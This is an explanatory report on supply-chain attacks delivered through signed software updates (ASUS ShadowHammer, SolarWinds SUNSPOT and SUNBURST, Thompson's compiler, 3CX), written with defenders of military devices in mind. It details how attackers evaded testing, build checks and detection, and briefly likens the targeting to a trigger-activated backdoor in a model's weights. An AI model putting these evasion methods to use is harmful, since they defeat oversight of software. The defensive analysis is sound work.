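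If someone had stolen the key, the delay would have given them a month to use it. But OpenAI had arranged for Apple to stop notarizing apps signed with the old certificate, so macOS would block a new fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. Waiting was reasonable because there was no sign of misuse and the notarization block limited what a thief could do with the key.

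The change still caused trouble. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complained that a Mac had moved the Codex app to the trash and that none of ChatGPT's suggested fixes had worked. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios. Some businesses let their Macs run only approved apps, which they recognise by the fingerprint (a hash) of the app's certificate. OpenAI told these businesses to update their lists.

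A radio that checks only the signature has no equivalent of notarization. If its maker waits a month to revoke a stolen key's certificate, the radio will accept the thief's malicious updates for that month. If the maker revokes the certificate at once and backdates the revocation, the radio may reject software that the unit depends on, at least if it checks signatures each time it starts. The maker can reduce this risk by having a second key ready and re-signing the approved files before revoking the certificate, but someone still has to deliver those files to every radio.

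Removing trust in a whole authority does far more damage. On 30 April, two weeks after DigiCert's last revocations, an update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus program wrongly identified two of DigiCert's root certificates as malware. Computers rely on these root certificates to verify the certificates of DigiCert's customers. Defender deleted them from some computers, which could then no longer make secure connections to websites with DigiCert certificates, heise reports. Microsoft corrected the error with another update. The newsletter of SANS, a security training organisation, says that Microsoft had told a reporter the error was related to the DigiCert breach, but Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, wrote on DigiCert's behalf that the two events were separate.

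### Forging a signature without the key

An attacker can sometimes make a valid signature without stealing a key or deceiving anyone at an authority. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, passed as a file from Windows Update because its makers had forged a certificate. They constructed two different inputs with the same hash under MD5, an old hash function, so a signature on one was also valid for the other. Zhao and colleagues consider such attacks largely impractical since Microsoft dropped MD5 certificates in 2013. An attacker can also work out the signing key by factoring the public key, as anyone can do with the number 33 in the earlier example. In September 2026 AI coding agents helped to raise the public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers to 896 bits, from the 829 bits reached in 2020, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.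 A 1,024-bit key is no longer safe against a well-resourced attacker. Public code signing requires at least 3,072 bits, which is still far too long to factor, but an old military device may have a 1,024-bit key built in. Anyone who factors that key can sign updates for every device that trusts it, and the maker will find no sign of a theft. If the device trusts the key directly, there is no certificate to revoke, so either the maker has to install a longer key in each device or the owner has to stop accepting updates that rely on the old one.

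## How did ASUS's own updater deliver malware meant for about 600 machines?

Between June and November 2018, attackers sent malware to customers of ASUS, a large Taiwanese computer maker, through the company's update program. The files had valid ASUS signatures and came from ASUS's own servers. They reached tens of thousands of computers, perhaps a million, but the attackers were interested in only about 600. Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019 and named it ShadowHammer. Its report, *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), is the fullest account.

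### What Live Update could do on a computer

ASUS Live Update came preinstalled on most ASUS computers. It automatically updated applications, drivers and the firmware that starts the computer before Windows loads, according to *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. An attacker who controlled the updater could therefore change almost any software on the machine.

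*Out-of-Box Exploitation*, by Kemp, Czub and Davidov, examined Live Update in 2016 along with update programs from four other computer makers. Windows started Live Update with administrator rights, and the program contacted an ASUS server when the user logged in and every hour afterward. The server sent back a list of updates with a command to run for each one. If the list marked an update as critical, Live Update installed it immediately without asking the user. It didn't check signatures on the list or the files, and it downloaded both over an unencrypted connection. The paper called this "remote code execution as a service", because anyone who could alter the traffic could run any program on the computer.

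Unless ASUS had added a signature check by 2018, Live Update would have run the attackers' files even without a signature. The signature still helped the attackers because security software tends to trust signed files. Kaspersky thinks this is part of why the attack went unnoticed for so long.

### From an old installer to a signed update

The attackers started with a genuine ASUS installer from March 2015. At first they replaced the function that runs when the program starts. Some time between the end of July and September 2018, they switched to altering a routine that runs as the program exits, which hid their code better. They wrote the code over existing data in the file, so the altered installer was exactly the same size as the original (Kaspersky, *ShadowHammer*, 2019).

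These changes broke the installer's original signature, so the attackers signed it again with an ASUS certificate. They put it on ASUS's update servers, and Live Update downloaded and ran it like any other update. A rule against installing old versions would not have helped, since anyone who can sign a file can also give it a new version number.

A few users were suspicious. In June 2018 someone posted a screenshot on Reddit of a "critical" ASUS update that had no name or version number. People in the discussion uploaded what they took to be the update to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs. Kaspersky later found that the uploaded file was not one of the malicious ones and was probably the genuine Live Update program. In September another user described an update with a release date of March 2015, and ASUS's American support account advised them to run a virus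 scan.

### Did the attackers copy a key or use ASUS's signing system?

Nobody has established how the attackers were able to sign their malware with ASUS's certificates. Kaspersky (2019) said in its first press release that they had used stolen certificates. In its technical report about four weeks later, it was more cautious, saying the attackers had most likely either obtained copies of the certificates with their private keys or used a computer in ASUS's network on which the certificates were installed.

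The attackers used two certificates that had both signed genuine ASUS software, at least 3,000 files in all, so it is very unlikely that an impostor had obtained them from the certificate authority. The genuine ASUS updates that Kaspersky compared with the malicious ones were signed with a different certificate, an extended validation one, whose key had to be kept in hardware. Kaspersky believes the attackers could not get access to that hardware. They did not need it, because Windows also accepted ASUS's less protected certificates. If a field radio accepts several of its maker's keys, an attacker needs to steal only the least protected one.

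None of the malicious files had a timestamp. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers left timestamps out to hide when they were working. But without them, the signatures stopped being valid when the first certificate expired on 1 August 2018, so the attackers had to switch to the second.

That switch is weak evidence that the attackers still had access to ASUS's network in August, because a company can renew a certificate for the same key pair, in which case a single theft would have been enough. Their reliance on an old installer is also inconclusive. Someone who could use ASUS's signing computer but not its build machines would have had to alter a finished file, but a thief with a copied key could have taken the same installer from any ASUS laptop.

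### How the malware chose its computers

Every network card has a hardware address, called a MAC address, which is a 48-bit number. The first half usually identifies the manufacturer and the second half the individual card. The altered installer read the addresses of all the network cards in the computer, computed the MD5 hash of each one, and compared the results with a list of hashes in its own code:

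> If the hash of a MAC address is on the list, download and run the second stage. Otherwise, do nothing further.

If there was a match, the malware contacted a server whose name resembled an ASUS site and sent it a report of which hash had matched. It then downloaded and ran logo.jpg, a file that contained program code instead of a picture. If there was no match, the malware made no network connection and only wrote a small file, idx.ini, containing three dates a week in the future.

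Kaspersky collected 230 different samples of the malware and found 14 different lists in them, with between 8 and 307 entries. Together they contained more than 600 addresses, which did not correspond exactly to 600 computers. Some entries were pairs of addresses that both had to match. One address belonged to a virtual network card and was the same for everyone with a certain version of VMware, a program for running one operating system inside another. The attackers paired it with the address of a real card to avoid infecting the wrong people. Another belonged to a Huawei USB modem, and all users of that model seem to have had the same address.

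The hashes concealed the addresses only weakly, because the possible addresses are few enough for a computer to search. *Unleash The Hash* (2019), a post by the security company Skylight Cyber, shows that even hashes designed to be slow to compute gave little protection. Kaspersky had used such hashes in a tool that let people check whether they were on the list. Skylight Cyber wanted to give defenders the whole list, so that they could compare it with all their computers at once. On a powerful rented computer, it tried every address under about 1,300 manufacturer prefixes, roughly 22 billion in total, and recovered 583 of the 619 addresses in less than an hour.

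Kaspersky did not know who the victims were, because a list of addresses doesn't reveal who owned the computers. It also did not know how the attackers had learned the addresses in advance. The second stage is also unknown, because the attackers shut down their server in November 2018, before anyone knew to look at it.

### The dispute over scale

Kaspersky counted more than 57,000 customers who had installed the altered updater, and Symantec found at least 13,000 affected computers among its own customers. Estimates of the total are higher. In its original announcement, quoted in eWeek's *Asus Confirms Attack Against Update Tool That Exposed Users to Risk*, Kaspersky said it could not calculate the total from its own data but that the attack was "possibly" affecting over a million users. CERT-EU estimated about 500,000.

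ASUS (2019) acknowledged an attack on its Live Update servers but said it had affected only "a small number of devices". A spokesman told Bloomberg (2019) that the number was several hundred. ASUS and Kaspersky were probably counting different things. Several hundred is about the number of addresses on the attackers' lists, which Kaspersky had given to ASUS on 8 March. In a later entry for a public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), ASUS counts a device as affected only if it had installed a compromised version and met the attackers' "targeting conditions".

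ASUS's count is a reasonable estimate of how many computers the attackers could have spied on, but it is too low as a measure of how many were exposed. The attackers' code ran on every computer that installed the file, and they could have sent out another version with a longer list at any time, as they did repeatedly during those months.

Kaspersky informed ASUS on 31 January 2019, two days after discovering the attack, and the public learned of it on 25 March. ASUS then released a new version of Live Update with additional verification and stronger encryption. CRN's *Asus Response To 'ShadowHammer' Hack* criticized the company for not explaining why the attack succeeded. Encryption between the server and the customer would not have prevented the attack, since the malicious file was already on the server.

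ASUS was slower to deal with the certificates. A month after Kaspersky's warning, it was still signing new software with one of the two certificates the attackers had used. Kaspersky wanted ASUS to revoke both but admitted this was very hard because so many genuine files depended on them. The malware's signatures had no timestamps, which should have made revocation easier. Even a late revocation date would have invalidated those signatures without affecting any genuine files timestamped before it.

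### Why a test on a sample of machines can miss the attack

Suppose a million computers receive the update, 600 of them are targets, and someone tests it on 1,000 computers chosen at random. Each computer has a 0.0006 chance of being a target, so the chance that the test includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^1,000 ≈ 0.45.

Even this very large test is more likely than not to include no targets. The testers would need about 5,000 computers for a 95% chance of including at least one.

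The calculation assumes that every copy of the malware contains all 600 addresses, but the longest list had 307 entries and the shortest had eight. If the testers install the same copy on all their computers, their chances depend on which list it contains:

| Computers tested | List of 8 | List of 307 | List of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 26% | 45% |

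Even if the tests include a targeted computer, the testers still have to notice that this one computer has downloaded a picture file from an unfamiliar server.

A vendor that tests updates on its own computers is less likely to catch targeted malware than one that tests on a random sample. ASUS tests on computers it owns, and the attackers had listed particular network cards that they already knew about. Unless some of those cards were in ASUS's laboratory, its engineers could not have seen the second stage there, however many computers they used. They may never have tested the altered files anyway. In February 2019 ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of all its Live Update tools since the start of 2018, and none of them was infected.

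An armed force that tests an update on twenty radios before issuing it to everyone has the same problem. If attackers know the serial numbers of one brigade's radios, they can make the malware act only on those radios, and the twenty test radios will work normally (a backdoor in a model's weights could similarly activate only on a particular input). Choosing the test radios at random from units in the field would help a little, but the table shows how many radios would have to be tested to catch the malware.

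This targeting hides what the malware does, but the code is in every copy. Kaspersky found it with a new feature in its products for detecting supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through a supplier. Anyone with the genuine 2015 installer could also have compared the two files and seen the changes. The idx.ini file was another clue, and it appeared on computers that were not on the list.

More recent attackers have chosen their targets without building a list into the malware. In April 2026 Kaspersky began to see infected copies of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images. The installers had valid signatures and came from the developer's own site, according to PolySwarm's *DAEMON Tools Backdoor Enables Targeted Follow-On Malware Operations* (2026). The attackers attempted several thousand infections in more than 100 countries but sent further malware to only about a dozen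 computers. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* explains that the malware first sent the attackers information about each computer, which they used to choose their targets. Researchers can't extract a list of victims from such a file, and a test computer will receive the later stages only if the attackers select it.

Attackers can also be selective about time. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, describe an attack on AOMEI, a maker of backup software. Between April and July 2026, the attackers repeatedly changed files on its update servers so that customers' computers downloaded malware, but only for minutes at a time. Anyone checking the server at other times would have found nothing wrong. When a security company warned AOMEI in June, AOMEI first suggested that somebody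 was altering its updates in transit, and the attackers struck at least twice more after the warning.

### Infected games from three other companies

When Kaspersky searched for similar malware, it found signed programs linked to three other companies: Electronics Extreme and Innovative Extremist in Thailand, and Zepetto in South Korea. *More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* (Schneier, 2019) lists three more South Korean victims that Kaspersky did not name: a game company, a conglomerate and a pharmaceutical company. Kaspersky thought the attackers probably belonged to a group called BARIUM, which researchers had already linked to malicious updates of CCleaner, a Windows cleanup program.

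The infected programs were video games, and the malicious code entered them while their developers were compiling them, not through changes to a finished file. Kaspersky found an altered copy of Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins pieces of compiled code into a complete program. The altered linker replaced a standard library with a malicious one only if the program had a name the attackers had chosen. It worked normally otherwise, so a developer who tested it on a different project would not have noticed anything. It is not known whether a developer installed this linker by mistake or the attackers put it there after breaking in.

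The malware in the games had no list of addresses. It sent the attackers a description of each computer and waited for commands, unless the computer was set to Russian or Simplified Chinese. It also stopped if it found certain analysis tools running, such as Wireshark, which records network traffic. A tester running Wireshark on an infected computer would therefore have seen no connections from the malware.

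## How did malicious code enter SolarWinds updates before they were signed?

In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, while the company's machines were building them. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its own key, as it did with every release, and posted them on its website. The attackers therefore didn't have to sign anything themselves, unlike the group that attacked ASUS, which altered a finished installer and had to sign it again. The backdoor let the attackers control infected computers remotely. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Russia denies involvement.

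The infected product was Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. NPR's April 2021 investigation, *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, describes how it shows IT staff all their servers, firewalls and printers on one screen. Its users included many Fortune 500 companies and much of the federal government, according to the security journalist Krebs (2021). An Orion server connects to nearly everything on the network it monitors, so it is an unusually good starting point for an intruder.

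### From the break-in to the discovery

SolarWinds first dated the attack to September 2019, the month of the earliest suspicious activity it had found when it published *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* in January 2021. About four months later, it reported that the intruders had been in its development environment and email for at least nine months before they ran a test in October 2019. That puts the break-in at around January 2019, the date that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses in *Cybersecurity* (2022).

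SolarWinds doesn't know how the intruders got in. Its three most likely explanations are a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a phishing message. Once inside, they gathered files that SolarWinds believes contained Orion's source code.

The attackers tested their method before using it. Adam Meyers, who led the investigation by the security company CrowdStrike, told NPR about a fragment of code he traced to 12 September 2019. It checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. The fragment was harmless, but from it the attackers learned that they could add code to Orion, have SolarWinds publish it, and find it again in the version customers downloaded. They came back in February 2020 with the real backdoor.

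| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The intruders enter SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | SolarWinds releases a version of Orion with the test changes |
| 20 February 2020 | The attackers compile SUNSPOT, the tool that inserts the backdoor |
| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs an infected component |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases infected versions of Orion |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
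| July 2020 | A security company, Volexity, suspects a SolarWinds update at a client |
| November 2020 | Another security company, FireEye, detects an intruder in its own network |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye informs SolarWinds |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings |

The attackers removed their code in June, which left less for SolarWinds to find. Customers who had already installed an infected version still had the backdoor.

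### How SUNSPOT changed the build

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into code that a computer can run. SolarWinds' programmers kept Orion's source code in a repository, which records every change. SUNSPOT ran on the build server, which copied the source code and compiled it to make a release.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, published in January 2021, gives the fullest description of the malware. Its file was named taskhostsvc.exe, which made it look like part of Windows, and a scheduled task ran it whenever the server started. Every second it searched the running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that manages a build. When it found one, it read from memory the command that had started the program and checked it for the location of Orion's project files. It did not alter other builds, which fits SolarWinds' report that it did not find the backdoor in any of its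 more than 70 other products.

If the build was for Orion, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced the original with a version containing the backdoor. The compiler then included the altered file in the build. When MsBuild.exe finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the saved copy.

| Moment | InventoryManager.cs in the repository | InventoryManager.cs on the build server |
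|---|---|---|
| A build of Orion starts | Clean | Clean |
| SUNSPOT finds MsBuild.exe | Clean | Replaced |
| The compiler reads the file | Clean | Contains the backdoor |
| MsBuild.exe finishes | Clean | Restored |
| SolarWinds signs the compiled program | Clean | Clean |

The attackers' biggest problem would have been a failed build, because developers would have investigated it. SUNSPOT therefore replaced InventoryManager.cs only if the original file's hash matched a value the attackers had stored. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file, SUNSPOT would have left it alone, because the attackers' version might no longer have worked with the rest of Orion. SUNSPOT stored the replacement encrypted and also checked its hash, so that a decryption error could not put gibberish into the source.

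An unfamiliar compiler warning could have caught a developer's attention, so the attackers turned warnings off just before their added code and back on after it. They also built a way to stop SUNSPOT remotely that let it finish any file replacement in progress, since killing it halfway could have left the altered file on the server. In Orion itself, the few lines that started the backdoor discarded any error they caused.

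Meyers told NPR that the attackers could have reconfigured SUNSPOT for any number of other products. CrowdStrike's analysis partly supports this. SUNSPOT could replace several files at once, although the copy investigators found replaced only one. Little in the tool's method was specific to Orion apart from the file names and hashes.

### Why code review and signing both missed it

SolarWinds says the attackers never changed its source repository, so a review of all the code there and its full change history would have found nothing wrong. Inspecting the source files on the build server would also have found nothing unless it happened during a build. Meyers thought the attackers timed the swap this way because they knew companies often audit their code just before a build.

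When the build finished, the signing system received a file from the usual server through the usual process and signed it, so the attackers did not need to copy the signing key or send anything to the signing system themselves. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the infected component carried a valid SolarWinds signature and that the update containing it came from SolarWinds' own download site.

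A defender could still have found the attack at SolarWinds by examining the build server, where people don't usually look. Its disk held SUNSPOT, the malware's scheduled task, and an encrypted log disguised as a VMware file. SC Media's *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize* points out that companies set up build servers for developers' convenience and tend to protect them less thoroughly.

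The backdoor was also in the compiled component that customers received, and could be recovered with a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable source. CrowdStrike printed the injected source beside the decompiled version, and the two are nearly identical. Anyone who decompiled the release and compared it with the repository would have found a large section of code that no SolarWinds programmer had written. The code might not have looked suspicious on its own, because the attackers named it after the Orion Improvement Program, a real SolarWinds feature.

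### What SUNBURST did on a customer's network

Orion loaded the backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, as an ordinary plug-in. The backdoor then did nothing for a random period of 12 to 14 days. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes what the backdoor checked after that.

The backdoor first checked the name of the customer's Windows domain, the group of computers that an organisation manages together. It stopped if the computer had no domain or if the name contained any of 15 pieces of text, including "swdev.local", "lab.brno", "solarwinds" and "test". Eckels and colleagues suspect that these referred to SolarWinds' internal networks, which the attackers wanted to avoid. Tests in SolarWinds' laboratory would therefore have missed the backdoor's activity, just as tests at ASUS would have missed ShadowHammer's second stage.

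SUNBURST also searched for analysis tools and security software. If it found certain programs or drivers running, it paused and tried again later. It could disable some security services by changing a Windows setting that took effect at the next restart. Finally, it checked that it could look up a SolarWinds internet address and waited if it could not.

If an armed force had tested the infected update for a week on an isolated network with "test" in its domain name, it would have found nothing, for three separate reasons: the malware's waiting period would not have ended, the domain name was on the malware's list of those to avoid, and the network had no internet connection.

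On a network that passed all the checks, SUNBURST contacted the attackers through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. It looked up a long name ending in avsvmcloud.com, a domain the attackers controlled. The first part of the name contained an ID number for the computer and an encoded form of the customer's domain name, so the attackers could see which organisation had installed the update before deciding what to do there.

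They gave their decision in the address they sent back. SUNBURST compared it with a built-in list of address ranges:

- One set of ranges meant that it should keep waiting and ask again later.
- Another set activated it, and a further reply gave the name of a second server that would send commands.
- A third set switched it off permanently.

After activation, SUNBURST could list and write files, start programs, collect details about the computer and restart it. It disguised its messages as data from the Orion Improvement Program. FireEye found at least one case in which the attackers used it to install further malware, which the company named TEARDROP. After that, the attackers preferred to log in with stolen passwords. They removed their backdoors once they had that access, so deleting the infected update would not have got rid of them.

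Isolation protected some customers. SolarWinds concluded that the attackers could not have reached an Orion server that had no internet access, because SUNBURST could not contact them. This offers only limited reassurance for an isolated military network, because SUNBURST was built for spying and needed outside instructions, which other malware may not need. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it and did its damage on computers that were often offline.

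### How many organisations received it, and how many did the attackers exploit?

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security advisor for cyber issues, said on 17 February that roughly 18,000 entities had downloaded the malicious update. She said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Together, these were about 0.6% of the entities that had downloaded the update, though Neuberger expected that investigators might find more.

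SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST. It complained that the media had reported 18,000 victims, when that figure was only a count of downloads. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access. For the rest, SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of DNS records, which showed that only a very small proportion of the connected servers had communicated with the attackers' command server. The company had an interest in a low number, but its estimate is close to the government's. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) likewise describes nearly 18,000 recipients and a smaller group of high-value targets.

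The smaller figure is the better measure of what the SVR stole. Neuberger warned that the attackers had probably obtained any files or emails on a compromised network, and NPR reported that the affected agencies included the Treasury, the Justice and Energy departments and the Pentagon. The larger figure is a rough upper limit on how many networks the attackers could have entered. They left most of those networks alone, which reduced the chance that somebody would notice.

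### How FireEye found it

Nobody discovered the attack by examining an update. In early July 2020, Steven Adair's company, Volexity, traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what might have been a bad SolarWinds update. Adair told NPR that the evidence seemed too weak to report. About three months later, Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, found a backdoor that appeared to come from Orion. The company worked with SolarWinds for three months without finding the cause, and SolarWinds closed the case.

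Government monitoring also missed the attack. The Department of Homeland Security's detection system, Einstein, recognised only known threats and did not scan software updates. The National Security Agency looks for attackers mainly in foreign networks, but these attackers had rented servers inside the United States from Amazon and GoDaddy.

FireEye began to uncover the attack when a member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the company's network. The team member called the employee, who had registered only one. Over the following weeks, FireEye discovered that an intruder had stolen the tools FireEye uses to test its clients' defences, and it traced the break-in to its Orion server. Its analysts decompiled the Orion component and found the backdoor. They telephoned SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December.

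FireEye published its findings the next day, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an emergency directive to federal agencies. Microsoft and other companies redirected traffic away from the attackers' domain, which stopped SUNBURST from receiving commands. FireEye, a victim whose business is investigating break-ins, had found the malware almost nine months after the first known signature on an infected component.

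### Thompson's compiler

The idea of attacking software between its source code and its finished form is much older than the SolarWinds attack. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The published version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), explains how to hide a backdoor that reading the source code will not reveal.

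Thompson's target was the Unix login program, which checks passwords. The first step was to alter the compiler so that it recognised the login program's source and added a second password, known to Thompson, that would work for any user. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But the compiler was written in C, the language it compiled, so people used the existing compiler to build each new one. Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once and installing it, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. From then on:

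> Compromised compiler + clean login source → login program with a secret password
>
> Compromised compiler + clean compiler source → compromised compiler

The backdoor would survive with "no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, however carefully you check its source. He also concluded that the same attack would work through any program that handles other programs.

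Thompson had actually built the altered compiler. After he remarked in a talk that nobody had ever asked for the code, Russ Cox, who leads work on the Go programming language, asked for it and ran it on a simulated 1970s computer, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023). The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, both finished by June 1975. At the time, Thompson let another group at Bell Labs obtain the compiler without telling them what it did. They became suspicious because a bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. Cox dates that review to June 1974, so the US military has known of the problem for half a century.

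Schneier (2021), in *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, connected SUNSPOT to Thompson's compiler backdoor a week after CrowdStrike's analysis appeared. Both attacks produced an infected program from a clean repository, and both activated only for one particular program. Thompson's code also stayed inactive when a user asked to see an intermediate version of the source, much as SUNSPOT restored the original file.

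SolarWinds' compiler correctly compiled the source it received, but SUNSPOT had changed that source a moment earlier. SUNSPOT also did not reproduce itself. If SolarWinds had built Orion from the same repository on an uninfected machine, the result would have been clean. With Thompson's attack, a second machine with the same compiler would have produced the same backdoor, and rebuilding the compiler from clean source would not have helped. The altered linker that Kaspersky found behind the infected video games is closer to Thompson's idea, because the build tool itself was malicious. So is the Induc virus, which lecture notes from NYU describe as the same attack in the wild.

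In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler showed how to defend against Thompson's attack by testing a suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one, a method called diverse double-compiling. As Cox explains it, the tester first uses the unrelated compiler, B, to compile the source of the suspect compiler, A, which produces a third compiler, C. If A is clean, A and C should behave identically, although their bytes will differ because different compilers produced them. The tester then compiles A's source again, once with A and once with C, and the two results should match exactly. If they do, either A and B are both clean or they contain the same backdoor, which is unlikely if they come from independent sources.

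Running a second build on a separate machine and comparing the results would have been enough for SolarWinds to catch SUNSPOT without this test. Cox similarly argues that attackers rarely need anything as clever as Thompson's compiler because there are much easier ways to poison software.

### How SolarWinds rebuilt its pipeline

By May 2021 SolarWinds was building its software in three separate environments, with different user credentials for each, and comparing the results. It announced a more thorough redesign, the Next-Generation Build System, in June 2022.

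SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a new build system that creates a fresh environment for each task and destroys it afterwards. SUNSPOT could not have persisted there in the same way, because it relied on a server that stayed in use for months and a scheduled task that survived restarts. Attackers would have to break in again for every build or alter the template from which the system creates its environments.

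Of the three environments, the standard one signs each step of the build and records it in a database that nobody can alter afterwards. The validation environment receives the same build jobs but has no connection to the internet, and only a few employees can use it. The security environment scans the product before release. If SUNSPOT infected only the standard environment, that environment would produce a component with the backdoor, the validation environment would produce one without it, and the mismatch would stop the release.

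This check works only if two clean builds give the same bytes, and normally they don't. When Cox compiled the same source from files with two different names, the results differed because the compiler had recorded the file name. The time, the folder and the user's name can also change the output. SolarWinds therefore had to change how it compiled all its products so that the same source always gives the same output, which is called a reproducible build. Outsiders who have the source can also check software this way.

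Comparing builds won't catch malicious code that an attacker gets into the repository, because all the environments will build it and the results will match. It also won't catch a compromised compiler that all the environments use, although SolarWinds said in 2021 that it also varied its build systems. An attacker could also infect each environment separately, as SolarWinds acknowledges, but would have to do so without any shared password and without making the outputs differ. That is much harder than what the SVR did in 2020, when it needed to infect only one server.

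Orion's source code is not public, so an agency that installs an update still can't repeat the build and compare the result. It can check SolarWinds' signature, as it could in 2020, but it has to trust that SolarWinds compared the builds before signing.

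## How did one signed installer lead to another at 3CX?

3CX makes telephone software for offices. In March 2023 its customers received a desktop app update that contained malware. Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* explains that the infected versions had the expected 3CX signatures and almost certainly came from an official 3CX server. 3CX hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Mandiant traced the break-in to another company's signed installer, which a 3CX employee had run on a personal computer in 2022. It attributed the attack to North Korea and, as Krebs (2023) reports, said it had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

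### From a trading program to a telephone app

The first installer was for X_TRADER, a futures trading program from Trading Technologies that banks and their clients used. Most of the dates below come from the journalist Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. The certificate's expiry date comes from 3CX. For the November 2022 date, ReversingLabs, a security company, cites an estimate by Volexity, another security company.

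| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | Trading Technologies tells customers it will retire X_TRADER |
| April 2020 | It retires the program |
| November 2021 | The attackers sign an altered installer, which appears on the company's website |
| 2022 | A 3CX employee installs it |
| August 2022 | The installer disappears from the website |
| October 2022 | The certificate expires |
| November 2022 | The attackers have access to 3CX's systems by about this time |
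| March 2023 | 3CX's customers download the infected app |
| 29 March 2023 | Security companies make the attack public |

The tampering with X_TRADER had probably happened by 1 November 2021, because its developer, Trading Technologies, counted downloads of the altered installer from that date. Cybersecurity Dive dates the tampering to early 2022.

3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports that the installer added a backdoor that gave the attackers administrator rights on the employee's computer. Mandiant believes they used the backdoor to steal the employee's 3CX login. Two days after the infection, they used that login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN, an encrypted connection for remote workers. They collected more passwords and moved from machine to machine until they reached the systems 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac apps.

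The attackers installed a backdoor called POOLRAT on the Mac build server. Wardle (2023), in *Mac-ing Sense of the 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, notes that Apple's built-in malware scanner had included a rule to detect POOLRAT since July 2020. Nobody has explained why the scanner didn't block it. Wardle suggests that the attackers may have used a version the rule didn't match.

3CX used these servers to compile and sign its software, so the malicious code was in place before signing, as with SUNSPOT at SolarWinds. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that 3CX initially said nobody had directly breached its development environment and blamed ffmpeg, an audio and video library (a file of ready-made code) that it had bundled with the app. ReversingLabs quotes a rebuttal that FFmpeg supplies only source code, which was clean, so any infected compiled copy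 was the vendor's responsibility. Mandiant's findings three weeks later supported the rebuttal.

### Why a retired program was still a way in

Trading Technologies had stopped supporting X_TRADER more than a year before the attackers altered it. But people could still download the program from the company's website, and the certificate was valid until October 2022. A signature check doesn't reveal whether the publisher still sells the product.

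Retiring the program also meant fewer people were paying attention to it. In *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, Zetter wonders how Trading Technologies' systems could have compiled and signed a discontinued product without anyone noticing. According to Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe*, the installer contained a legitimate X_TRADER program along with the malicious files, so the attackers could have repackaged an old release, as a different group had done at ASUS, instead of compiling a new one. They would then have needed only a way to sign it. Trading Technologies said it would struggle to find out what had happened, because it had shut down all the systems that ran the software.

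Google's threat researchers missed a chance to find the installer in February 2022, when they discovered that North Korean hackers had planted code on Trading Technologies' website to attack visitors. Zetter writes that the researchers evidently didn't know the site also offered the altered installer, which stayed there for another six months.

The company says it did not use this certificate to sign any other product. If it already had the certificate when it retired X_TRADER in April 2020, it could have had the certificate revoked as of that date. Copies with an earlier timestamp would have stayed valid, but the attackers' signature from November 2021 would not. Revoking a certificate usually risks disabling genuine updates, but a retired product doesn't get new ones. In April 2023, after the attack had become public, the certificate had expired but was still not revoked. A radio maker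 that stops producing a model could similarly revoke that model's signing certificate, or at least watch for new signatures made with it.

### How an altered file kept Microsoft's signature

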